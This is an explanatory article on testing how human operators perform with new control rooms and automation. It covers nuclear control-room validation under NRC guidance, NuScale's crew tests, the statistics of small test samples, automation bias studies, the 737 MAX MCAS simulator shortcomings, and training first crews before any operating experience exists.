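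The crews should be licensed operators, or people very similar to them, with a realistic spread of age and experience. The NRC tells applicants to avoid members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews with a reputation for being good. They would all probably do better than the crews who will run the plant. Participants should receive much the same training as real operators until their performance stops improving, but they should not practise the test scenarios. If they were still learning when the test began, the later scenarios would look easier than the earlier ones.

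NUREG-0711 sets no minimum number of crews. Most tests have only a few crews, so random assignment could easily give one of them all the hard scenarios. Testers therefore balance the scenarios deliberately. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate this with a Latin square, an arrangement in which each scenario comes once in each position. For three crews and scenarios A, B and C, it could look like this:

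| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | A | B | C |
| Crew 2 | B | C | A |
| Crew 3 | C | A | B |

The arrangement stops one scenario from always benefiting from practice, but it doesn't remove every effect of order. Two of the three crews do B immediately after A, so if A teaches something useful for B, the results for B will be too good.

### Measures and pass marks

In an invented scenario, the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop, and the crew has 30 minutes to start a backup pump before the generators boil dry. A test plan for this scenario might divide the measures as follows.

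| What testers measure | In this scenario | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state | Lowest water level in the steam generators | Pass/fail |
| Main task | Time until the backup pump starts | Pass/fail |
| Work with the screens | Time spent finding and arranging displays | Diagnostic |
| Situation awareness | Whether operators, when asked, know which pumps are running | Diagnostic |
| Workload | Operators' ratings of how hard they had to work | Diagnostic |
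| Teamwork | Whether the supervisor hears about the failed pumps promptly | Diagnostic |
| Physical fit | Whether operators can read the level from their seats | Diagnostic |

Pass/fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic measures help explain the result. A crew that starts the pump after 26 minutes, four minutes before the limit, has passed. But if the video shows that the crew spent 15 of those minutes looking for the right screen, the design has a fault, and the next crew could easily miss the limit. Another crew may report a heavy workload and still start the pump after eight minutes. The workload then needs a closer look, but it is not a reason to reject the control room.

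The plan also has to justify each pass mark. An engineering calculation, such as how fast the water boils away, is the firmest basis because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the crew. Applicants can also compare the results with those from an existing control room or a range of earlier ones, or with a standard set by experts. The NRC asks them to allow a margin, since performance may vary somewhat more in service than in the test. In the pump scenario, an applicant might therefore set the limit at 20 minutes instead of 30.

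Applicants have to choose these limits before the test, because it is too easy to justify 26 minutes afterwards. Expert standards are especially vulnerable to this, since the experts may have watched the crew struggle and sympathised. The NRC therefore won't approve a plan unless it already includes the detailed scenarios, measures and criteria.

### From the pilot run to the retest

Testers start with a pilot run, using people who will not take part in the real test, to check that the scenarios work and that the recording equipment captures what the analysis needs. All participants in the real test then get the same briefing, but they may still try harder than usual because they are being watched, or guess which result the testers want. The testers may also judge a crew kindly because they like the design. The NRC therefore wants a validation team that had no part in the design, and a second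 group to check the analysis.

The analysts compare each result with its criterion and check whether measures of the same thing agree. If operators' answers show that they understood the plant's condition but the observers thought they didn't, someone needs to find out why. The applicant must also record the test's limitations. One example the NRC gives is that a simulator has no conflict between safety and production, since shutting down a simulated reactor costs the company nothing.

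A result that misses its criterion becomes a "human engineering discrepancy", the NRC's term for a mismatch between the control room and the people using it. The applicant has to resolve any discrepancy found by a pass/fail measure before the NRC will accept the design. The applicant may leave lesser ones uncorrected if it can justify them, but several small faults can add up. For example, five mislabelled switches on the same panel suggest that nobody checked the labels, even if each error may be harmless alone.

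After a correction, the applicant normally repeats the kind of check that found the fault. A corrected label only needs to be inspected again, but a crew's failure in a scenario generally calls for another simulator run. The original crew now knows what is coming, so a convincing retest needs a new crew or a changed scenario. The retest should also cover neighbouring tasks, because moving a control to help with one task can make another harder.

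### NuScale's twelve reactors

NuScale Power, a US company, designed a plant in which a crew of six would run 12 small reactors from one control room. No US plant had worked this way, so the company first tested the staffing. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in August 2016 two crews each completed three scenarios, which included the events with the highest workload. Staff from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) watched one of the two weeks of testing. *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the NRC's safety evaluation of the design, reports that in one event the power of a single reactor rose unexpectedly, and the operators identified the change within seconds of it appearing on the screens.

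The full validation was larger, with three crews and 12 scenarios (NuScale, 2020). The crews were trained much like candidates for an operator's licence. Of the 22 participants, nine had held commercial reactor licences, eight had worked at commercial or naval reactors without such a licence, and five had engineering degrees but no operating experience. The NRC reviewed the scenarios and the test plan so that NuScale could correct any problems with the method before running the test.

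The test lasted seven weeks, and NRC staff watched two of them in July and August 2018. The scenarios included automation failures, trouble at several reactors at once, and a control room evacuation. Two columns in the simulator room, which the real control room would not have, sometimes blocked the operators' view. The NRC accepted the columns because they made the operators' job harder.

A more serious departure from NUREG-0711 was that some of the observers had helped to design the control room. NuScale argued that these observers knew what the displays were meant to do and could tell when a display failed. It added two independent observers, kept everyone's original notes, and used objective criteria for the most serious discrepancies. The NRC found this reasonable for a new kind of plant. But if an independent observer disagreed with how the team had classified a problem, the decision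 went to NuScale's senior operations managers, who had an interest in the result. A panel from outside the company would have been better.

The crews made several errors, but none affected safety or led anyone to operate the wrong equipment. The test produced no discrepancies in the most serious category. It included the two operator actions that mattered most in the risk analysis, and the results indicated that trained operators could complete them in the time assumed. The NRC concluded that the results supported both the control room and the crew of six.

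The NRC's staff saw no apparent errors of commission, in which an operator does something wrong instead of leaving something out, but acknowledged that so small a test was unlikely to reveal them. This limitation matters especially for NuScale's plant, because its safety analysis doesn't rely on any operator action to control the accidents the plant was designed for. The operators could do little harm by failing to act, so the greater risk is that they interfere with a system that is working. Nobody has built the 12-reactor plant, so there is no operating record to compare with the simulator results.

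### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose crews fail a proportion p of all runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of one success is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results:

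upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 12 successes in a row, 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.78, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the crews' failure rate is about 22%. The 12 successes therefore don't rule out a failure rate above one run in five.

| Independent runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in 12 runs, the upper bound rises to 34%. A team that allowed one failure would need 93 runs instead of 59 to get the bound down to 5%. Confirming a risk analysis that assumes operators succeed 99 times out of 100 would take about 300 runs without a failure. A validation can show that people are able to do a task in the time available, but it can't confirm a failure rate as low as 1%.

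A test with three crews and 12 scenarios, like NuScale's, provides at most 36 runs, and the 8% in the table would be too optimistic even if all of them succeeded. Runs by the same crew are not independent, because its members bring the same knowledge and habits to each one. Suppose a quarter of all crews misread a certain display every time, and the rest never do. The chance that none of three randomly chosen crews misreads it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. If each crew does 12 runs with that display, the chance of a perfect record is still 42%, because each crew only repeats its first result. With 36 independent runs and the same overall failure rate, that chance would be about 1 in 31,000.

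Using different scenarios doesn't solve this, because they test different things. Three crews that all handle a broken steam pipe give three results for that accident, whatever they did in the other 11 scenarios. The applicant has also chosen unusually hard scenarios, so even an exact failure rate for the test wouldn't be the failure rate in service.

Running 59 independent trials would take 59 crews, or 354 people in crews of six, which is far more trained operators than a new design has. Measuring times helps, because a time contains more information than a pass. If three crews start the backup pump after 4, 5 and 6 minutes, against a limit of 30, and times follow a normal distribution, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of crews would start it within about 13 minutes. However, a normal distribution is a poor model of how long surprised crews take.

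Retesting can also make the results misleading. Suppose crews using a control room fail 20% of runs, and the runs are independent. They have a 7% chance of passing all 12 runs in a test. If the applicant responds to each failed test with a change that has no effect and then tries again, the chance of at least one perfect test in three attempts is about 19%. Applicants should therefore report every attempt and explain why each correction should work.

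For these reasons the NRC asks applicants for both the statistical and the logical basis of their conclusion. The logical basis might be that the crews had plenty of time to spare, understood what was happening, and did as well in the hardest scenarios as in the easy ones, and that their errors had fixable causes. Reviewers have to judge how convincing this is, and they can be wrong, but their judgement is a better reason to accept a control room than a count of 12 successes alone.

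### One late test or several earlier ones

The turbine-control studies in Idaho found many faults while the screens were still easy to change. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, argue that the nuclear industry has overemphasized the final test. They point out that NUREG-0711 devotes a long chapter to verification and validation but only about two pages to tests during design. They also think that a single big test is poorly suited to utilities that replace old controls a few at a time, because such a control room may have no finished state to validate for years.

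Boring and Lau propose a safety case instead, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. To support the claim that operators can stop the turbine in time, for example, a utility might combine a specialist's check of the button, timings from a prototype and timings from the final system. Early evaluations could be quick and cheap, as long as the data were good enough for the decision. They call this "As Low As Reasonable Assessment", a play on the nuclear industry's rule for limiting radiation doses.

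Both researchers attended an expert workshop held in February 2015 by the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. They report that one of its main themes was how to establish reasonable confidence in both a design and its validation. The agency developed the idea in a 2019 report on multi-stage validation. In this approach, an applicant plans a series of tests as the design matures and combines the evidence from them.

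The two sides disagree less than it may appear. O'Hara and colleagues also wanted several kinds of evidence to agree, since each has its own biases. The NRC also recommends tests during design, but treats them as separate from validation because they are used to explore design choices, while validation checks that the finished design meets its requirements.

That distinction is a good reason to keep a final test. Early tests examine a design that engineers then change, often because of what the tests showed. If crews succeed in 20 runs on a prototype and 12 on the final version, only the 12 count as successes for the final version. Some faults also appear only when the alarms, procedures and automation are all in place. Early tests rarely have independent observers or fixed pass marks, and adding them would make the tests less useful for design, because the designers need to be in the room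 asking questions.

But if the final test is the only one, it finds faults when they are expensive to fix and everyone involved has a strong interest in a pass. It is better to look for faults early, then use a final test to check the complete system. The earlier results can help in choosing the scenarios the final test needs most. The final test can be small for a small upgrade, and NRC guidance already allows an owner to skip it when the change would have little effect on workload or errors.

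The NRC also makes some decisions before a final test is possible. When it reviewed the US460, a later NuScale design, the control room was not yet complete, but the NRC found that the design process gave reasonable assurance that the finished room would comply. That finding is a judgement about how the company works, and it can't establish how crews will perform in the finished room.

### Plants with few or remote operators

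In June 2026, the NRC's website still had the third revision of NUREG-0711 (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). Its criteria refer to a main control room with a shift crew, but some advanced reactors may have very few operators, or operators at another site. Under Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, operators can work under a general licence instead of individual ones if their plant doesn't rely on operators to control accidents. The NRC's 2024 draft of these rules also replaced fixed crew sizes with a staffing plan that the applicant had to support with human factors analysis. Before then, NuScale had needed to ask for its own staffing rule.

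If a plant requires no operator action in an accident, most of the timed actions in a normal validation no longer apply. The test should then focus on whether operators leave working safety systems alone and notice when one is not working. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the plant's condition and cut it back, and part of the core melted. A validation for a highly automatic plant needs scenarios that tempt operators to make the same mistake, for example with a false reading that makes a working cooling system look dangerous.

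If the operator works remotely, the test has to cover the communications link as well. The simulator has to reproduce the link's delays, and some scenarios should cut the link. If the remedy is to send someone to the reactor, the test has to include the journey. An operator who watches several sites should also face problems at two of them at once, as NuScale's crews did when running several reactors from one control room.

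## Testing how operators respond when automation fails

When automation fails, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act in time. Testers need to measure each step separately, because problems at different steps have different remedies. If a crew has 20 seconds and spends 15 looking at the wrong gauge, moving the cut-off switch closer will save almost no time.

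The basic method is failure injection, in which testers put a fault into the simulated machine while people are operating it. They can inject the fault at its source, for example by making a sensor send a false reading, or inject only its effect, by moving the part that the false reading would have moved. Injecting only the effect is easier, and one run can represent a failure that could have many causes. Boeing used this second approach to test the 737 MAX, so its test pilots did not experience most of the warnings that the crews of two aircraft received before they crashed.

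### Monitoring automation that nearly always works

People are poor at watching for failures in a system that seldom fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the missed faults, so the faults were easy enough to see, and the busy volunteers had mostly stopped checking.

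Automation bias can lead operators to miss a problem because the automation didn't report it, or to follow the automation when it is wrong. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among students tested on a simulated flight. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

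Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a review of mostly medical studies, found a much smaller average effect. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The size of the bias depends on the task, so a designer can't apply a figure from mammography to a cockpit.

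*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. When automation did more of the task, people performed better and had a lower workload while it worked, but they performed worse when it failed and knew less about what the system was doing. These harms were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

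Jamieson and Skraaning reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that this trade-off did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. Trained crews may well be better protected than lone volunteers, since one member can catch what another misses. But licensed operators in a simulator usually expect trouble, so their success there is weak evidence of how they would respond on a quiet night shift.

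### Why frequent or announced failures flatter the operator

Simulator time is expensive, so testers are tempted to put many failures into each session, which changes the task. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The rare targets were no harder to see, but people gave up searching sooner.

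A crew that meets eight failures in a two-hour simulator session starts to expect them. After the second or third, its members check the gauges more often, take every warning seriously and remember where the switches are. In service, they might fly for years without seeing the same failure. An average over all eight runs therefore includes mostly responses from a crew that was already expecting something to fail.

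Announcing the failure is worse still, because it removes the surprise that makes responses slower and more varied in real operation. Frequent failures are good enough for comparing two displays if both groups get the same number. But when testing whether crews can respond within a fixed time limit, testers should count only each crew's response to its first failure, which should be unannounced.

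### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and one angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still above the threshold five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To prevent any further movement by MCAS, they had to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout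 switches.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor had been reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots corrected all but the last few movements. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 on board. Its crew did use the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. About half a minute before impact they evidently turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

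Another Lion Air crew had flown the first aircraft with the same fault the day before and survived. After several movements, the captain turned the motor off and then on again, and when the problem returned, he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The three flights show that crews can respond very differently to much the same failure.

### What Boeing put into the simulator

Boeing had to judge how serious an unwanted MCAS movement would be, because that rating determined how reliable the system had to be. Boeing rated the hazard "major" in normal flight. By convention, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which would destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. MCAS depended on a single sensor, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out the design.

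The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that trained crews would recover from the failure. If the failure happened once in 100,000 hours and one crew in ten couldn't recover, there would be one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

Company pilots tested this in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, engineers moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. They did not simulate a failed sensor, which would also have set off several warnings. One was the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

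| What the pilots would notice | Boeing's test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Control column getting heavier | Yes | Yes |
| Nose going down | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Warning that the two airspeeds disagree | No | Yes |
| Warning that the two altitudes disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to evaluate the pilots' response to the stabiliser's movement regardless of its cause. Different causes can look different from the cockpit, so this was not a reasonable shortcut. A false angle-of-attack reading sets off the stick shaker on take-off, while the flaps are still out and MCAS cannot yet operate. The accident crews were therefore already dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments when the stabiliser moved, whereas in Boeing's test the moving stabiliser was the only fault.

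Boeing's written analysis missed the same problem for a different reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Boeing had analysed what it considered the worst sensor failure, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that combination catastrophic but too unlikely to worry about, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It never separately analysed the failure of one sensor, which was less severe but much more likely. The worst case can be a bad choice of test because it may be so improbable that nobody has to design for it.

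### Four seconds, and the pilot who took more than ten

Under the FAA's test-flight guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a deliberate failure, to approximate an ordinary pilot's delay. They usually allow one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to be assuming this four-second response in their designs. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a four-second response would leave an error of 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected to be easy to correct.

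The team found no study to support the three-second figure. It dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA experiments with private pilots had recorded delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. The guidance also required manufacturers to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they never had to show that one second was long enough.

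Boeing had seen a slower response in its own simulator. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes an engineer's email of 1 November 2012 about two pilots. They had faced a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving without a command) during a tightening turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic" because the aircraft had gained too much speed.

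The engineer was right to ask whether to rate the failure catastrophic on the assumption that some pilots would respond too slowly. Boeing kept the lower rating, and six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 described four seconds as a typical response time and more than ten as slow. Two pilots are too few to establish a typical response time, and these two were probably quicker than airline pilots would be because they were test pilots helping to assess this hazard.

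The session only approximated the accidents, however. Boeing's documents describe a stabiliser that kept moving until the pilot reacted, whereas the original MCAS could move it only 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS could also help at low speeds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the original movement would have ended after about two seconds, but the new one lasted about nine. A pilot who waited ten seconds would now experience the full movement, so the slow run from 2012 had become far more relevant to MCAS.

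The NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator after the change, and they kept the rating. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the software that included the low-speed changes. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS movements were no worse than one. It assumed that the crew would correct each movement before the next began, when the test should have measured whether they would.

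A few months after the change, a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept operating. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one engineer replied that this was not a safety matter, although a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up badly out of trim. Another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was false, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. A simulator run with a false reading would have shown the error within minutes.

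### How Boeing and the FAA explained it

Boeing reviewed its own work in December 2018, after the first accident, and told the FAA that it had found no violation of its process or the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the FAA reached the same conclusion in an early 2019 draft, which it never finalised. The committee's staff accepted that the aircraft might have complied with the rules, and took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned whether Boeing had met several requirements. It also found that Boeing had treated pilots as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard, contrary to Boeing's own design instructions.

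They also disagreed about the ten-second run. Boeing could find no record of giving the FAA the documents that mentioned it. The MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that he had not known about the run but had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did nothing. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, similarly answered that the procedure for a runaway stabiliser was well known. Both answers are true, but neither addresses what the simulator run showed, which is that a professional who knew the procedure might not respond in time.

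The parties also disagreed about what the FAA knew of the 2016 change. Boeing said it had told the agency many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it operate on test flights. The committee found some such communications, but the safety documents had not been updated to match. The international team concluded that separate groups had each received only part of the information. This seems the fairest account, since an engineer could have heard that MCAS worked at lower speeds without learning that it could move the stabiliser four times as far.

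The NTSB criticized Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots, and it was concerned that other manufacturers had made the same mistake. One of its seven recommendations to the FAA was to have manufacturers account for every resulting alert wherever they had assumed that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. Others asked the FAA to develop cockpit systems that would help pilots find the most urgent problem, and proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already pointed out in 2002 that no satisfactory method existed.

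### A trim wheel that was too easy to turn

After pilots switch off the electric motor, they have to move the stabiliser by turning a large wheel beside their seats. The further the aircraft is out of trim and the faster it is flying, the harder the wheel is to turn. A crew that corrects the trim with the electric switches before turning off the motor therefore has little left to do by hand, while a crew that turns the motor off first, as the Ethiopian crew did, may be unable to turn the wheel.

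The simulators gave pilots and engineers little chance to discover this. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried Boeing's engineering simulator, it found that the simulator did not reproduce the forces on the wheel. Airline training simulators had a separate fault, which made the wheel too easy to turn in conditions like those of the Ethiopian flight. In May 2019, Boeing acknowledged that the software in these simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions and said it had corrected the software. A crew could have practised the whole procedure successfully and concluded that the order of the steps hardly mattered.

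No one can tell whether more accurate wheels in the simulator would have saved the second aircraft, because the airlines did not require MAX pilots to practise this failure there. But with the inaccurate wheels, even a test that injected a false sensor reading, presented every warning and recruited ordinary crews could have recorded recoveries that were impossible in the real aircraft. Testers need to check the forces on any control that the recovery depends on, at the speeds and settings that a slow crew would reach.

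### The tests before the MAX returned

The FAA took more than 20 months to clear the MAX to fly again after grounding it. It conducted about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's (FAA, 2020). Most of the test evidence therefore still came from the manufacturer, but this time the FAA did not delegate any approval connected with MCAS.

FAA test pilots used Boeing's engineering simulator to test failures, including flight control computer faults that could move the stabiliser even when every sensor was working correctly. Press reports in June 2019 said that an FAA pilot had difficulty recovering quickly enough in one session. The FAA calls the underlying fault extremely remote, but Boeing had to remove it because it required a timely response from the crew. Boeing made the two flight control computers check each other's commands and stop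 any false command.

The New York Times reported that crews from several airlines also flew emergencies in a Boeing simulator in December 2019, and that many got through them without following the correct procedures. Boeing then dropped its long-held position that pilots moving from the previous 737 didn't need simulator training for the MAX. In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union spent about nine days at a simulator near London evaluating the new procedures and training. The pilots came from all four jurisdictions and varied in experience, so they were much more representative than two test pilots.

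The resulting changes went well beyond training:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not operate on one false reading.
- It moves the stabiliser only once each time the angle becomes too steep.
- It always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose with the column.
- The warning that the two sensors disagree now works on every MAX. On more than 80% of the original aircraft it did not, and Boeing had missed this when it tested the software in 2015.
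- Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures.

The most important change was to the FAA's test of acceptability, which now requires that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is a better rule than assuming a ten-second response instead of a four-second one, because some crew will eventually take longer than ten seconds.

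But the new software did not remove the other warnings. One false sensor reading can still keep the stick shaker going for a whole flight. When European regulators cleared the MAX in January 2021, they allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA did not adopt that procedure at the time.

### What the rules now require

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, Congress told the FAA to require a new safety assessment for each significant change to an existing airliner design, using realistic pilot response times. If a system can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, the manufacturer must disclose how it works and how it fails. When manufacturers evaluate how pilots will operate a new aircraft, they must include airline pilots with different levels of experience, some from foreign airlines.

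The act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for ranking warnings by urgency. Two more versions of the MAX were not ready in time, so Congress exempted them, provided that Boeing added another check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and that airlines fitted both to existing MAX aircraft. This was a sensible compromise for pilots who fly several versions of the 737, but it leaves them with an older warning system that doesn't rank alerts by urgency.

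In August 2024, the FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments, bringing it closer to Europe's. The international team had complained in 2019 that the delay in this revision let manufacturers keep following "geriatric" guidance. European guidance lets an engineer treat a crew action as certain to happen once someone has evaluated it and found it reasonable. A manufacturer can therefore repeat Boeing's mistake under the newer rules if its evaluation consists of two test pilots and a failure announced in advance. GAMA's 2025 guide addresses part of this problem, the choice of pilots.

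### A recipe for the test

1. Inject the root fault. For MCAS, testers should make one angle-of-attack sensor read 20 degrees too high and let the real software do whatever follows. They should start the fault when it could start in service, because a sensor that fails on take-off gives the crew minutes of confusion before the stabiliser moves. If engineers can't connect the real software, they have to list every effect of the fault and have someone else check the list.

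2. Present every alert that the fault would cause, in the right order and at the right volume. This includes alerts from systems that the design team considers somebody else's responsibility. The controls needed for recovery should be as heavy and as slow as the real ones.

3. Use crews like those who will operate the machine, including recently qualified ones. They should have only the training and manuals that ordinary crews will have. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first accident, so a test pilot who knew about it could not represent them.

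4. Don't announce the failure, and keep each crew's first response separate from its later ones. Testers should let the run continue after the first correct action, because a crew may undo it, as the captain of the surviving Lion Air flight briefly did.

5. Record when the crew noticed the problem, when it identified it and when it acted, and report the slowest responses as well as the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from a simulated self-driving car in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Among drivers with nothing else to do, the median was about 4.6 seconds, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26. The drivers were under no pressure to hurry, so the figures don't apply to an emergency, but they show how much a median can hide. Even if every crew in a small test succeeds, the time limit needs a generous margin. If one crew fails,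 the designers should assume that others will, and change the machine before they try to change the pilots.

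## Training operators before release

Nobody can teach the first crew of a new machine from experience, because nobody has operated it. The instructors have read the same documents as the designers, and the simulator runs partly on predictions, so any mistake in those documents can pass into the lessons.

### From the design to the lessons

NASA began planning the training for Artemis II around 2021, about two years before the crew's first lesson. In NASA's *Developing Artemis II Training* (2024), the mission's chief training officer, Jacki Mahaffey, describes her team's training needs analysis. The team listed every task in the mission, from putting on the suits to leaving the capsule after splashdown, and worked out what the astronauts had to know for each one. They grouped the results into lessons, printed a page for each and laid the pages out on the floor to find the best order. The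 crew started with the basic systems and routine work in orbit, and learned ascent and re-entry later because those phases are faster and more complex.

Suppose a reactor has a relief valve that can stick open. The crew must notice when this happens and close a second valve behind it. To do so, they need to know which readings indicate an open valve, and whether the panel light shows the valve's actual position or only the signal sent to it. The lesson is a simulator run in which the valve sticks open while the light indicates that it has closed. The crew passes if it closes the second valve before too much water escapes.

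US nuclear rules define a similar method, the systematic approach to training. The plant owner analyses the job, derives learning objectives from it, builds the training around them, tests trainees against them, and revises the course after seeing how the trainees perform at work. The last step is impossible for a first crew. The method also depends on designers disclosing what the machine does, but most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software.

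Instructors have to practise too. Mahaffey sits in on their trial lessons and pretends to be a student, which helps her find what an expert has forgotten to explain. She warns that early lessons may be only a "90% solution", with some questions about the spacecraft still open. In aviation, the manufacturer's pilots usually train the first instructors, and an FAA board tries out the proposed course before setting the minimum training for the type. Test pilots know the aircraft best, but it is hard for them to notice what would confuse a newcomer.

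### Training on provisional data

An airline can start training pilots in a simulator before the aircraft's manufacturer has finished its flight tests. Under the FAA's rules for interim qualification, the manufacturer must supply at least predicted data, checked against a limited set of flight tests, and explain how it made the predictions. Interim qualification normally lasts two years. The simulator's sponsor must apply for full qualification within 12 months of the final data's release or before the two years are up, whichever comes first.

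A pilot must also confirm that the simulator handles like the aircraft. If the aircraft has no type certificate yet, the FAA accepts a pilot qualified on an aircraft of similar size and layout. This is understandable because few people have flown the new aircraft, but such a pilot can judge only whether the simulator handles like a plausible aircraft of that kind. A sponsor should borrow one of the manufacturer's test pilots if it can.

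The simulator must then continue to match the aircraft. A sponsor that learns of revised data must notify the FAA. Before training anyone on a modified simulator, the sponsor must give notice and either wait 21 days without an objection, get approval sooner or pass a new evaluation. The FAA can also order changes to all affected simulators for safety reasons. If a modification affects the simulator's qualification, the sponsor must post a notice for users, but pilots who have already finished training there won't see it, so the airline needs to know which version each pilot trained on. Those pilots need to hear about a correction that adds 200 metres to the landing distance before their next flight, but a slight change to a warning tone can probably wait until their next session.

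NASA reduced this problem for Orion, the Artemis capsule, by combining the vehicle's flight software and a simulated environment in one package. Engineers can load an update in a prototyping laboratory, see how it changes the displays and try the procedures. They can also run the same package in the main training simulator, which avoids the delay and errors of rewriting each software change for it. The thrusters and the surroundings are still simulated.

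### Three ways to qualify a crew

A type rating is a pilot's qualification to fly one type of aircraft. After classroom lessons and practice on simpler devices, pilots train in a full flight simulator and then take a test in which an examiner simulates failures such as an engine fire. Experienced pilots can earn the rating without flying the aircraft, so their first landing in it may be with passengers on board, beside a check pilot who can take over.

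US reactor operators take a written examination of 75 questions, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test. In the simulator, candidates work as a crew while NRC examiners grade each person. Candidates also walk through tasks elsewhere in the plant and explain what they would do. The plant owner's staff often write the examination for the NRC's approval, so the examiners must make sure candidates haven't practised the test scenarios.

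Candidates normally also spend months as an extra person on shift. If the plant has never run, they must instead spend time at similar plants and work on the new plant's procedures and system tests.

| | Airline type rating | Reactor operator's licence | Artemis II |
|---|---|---|---|
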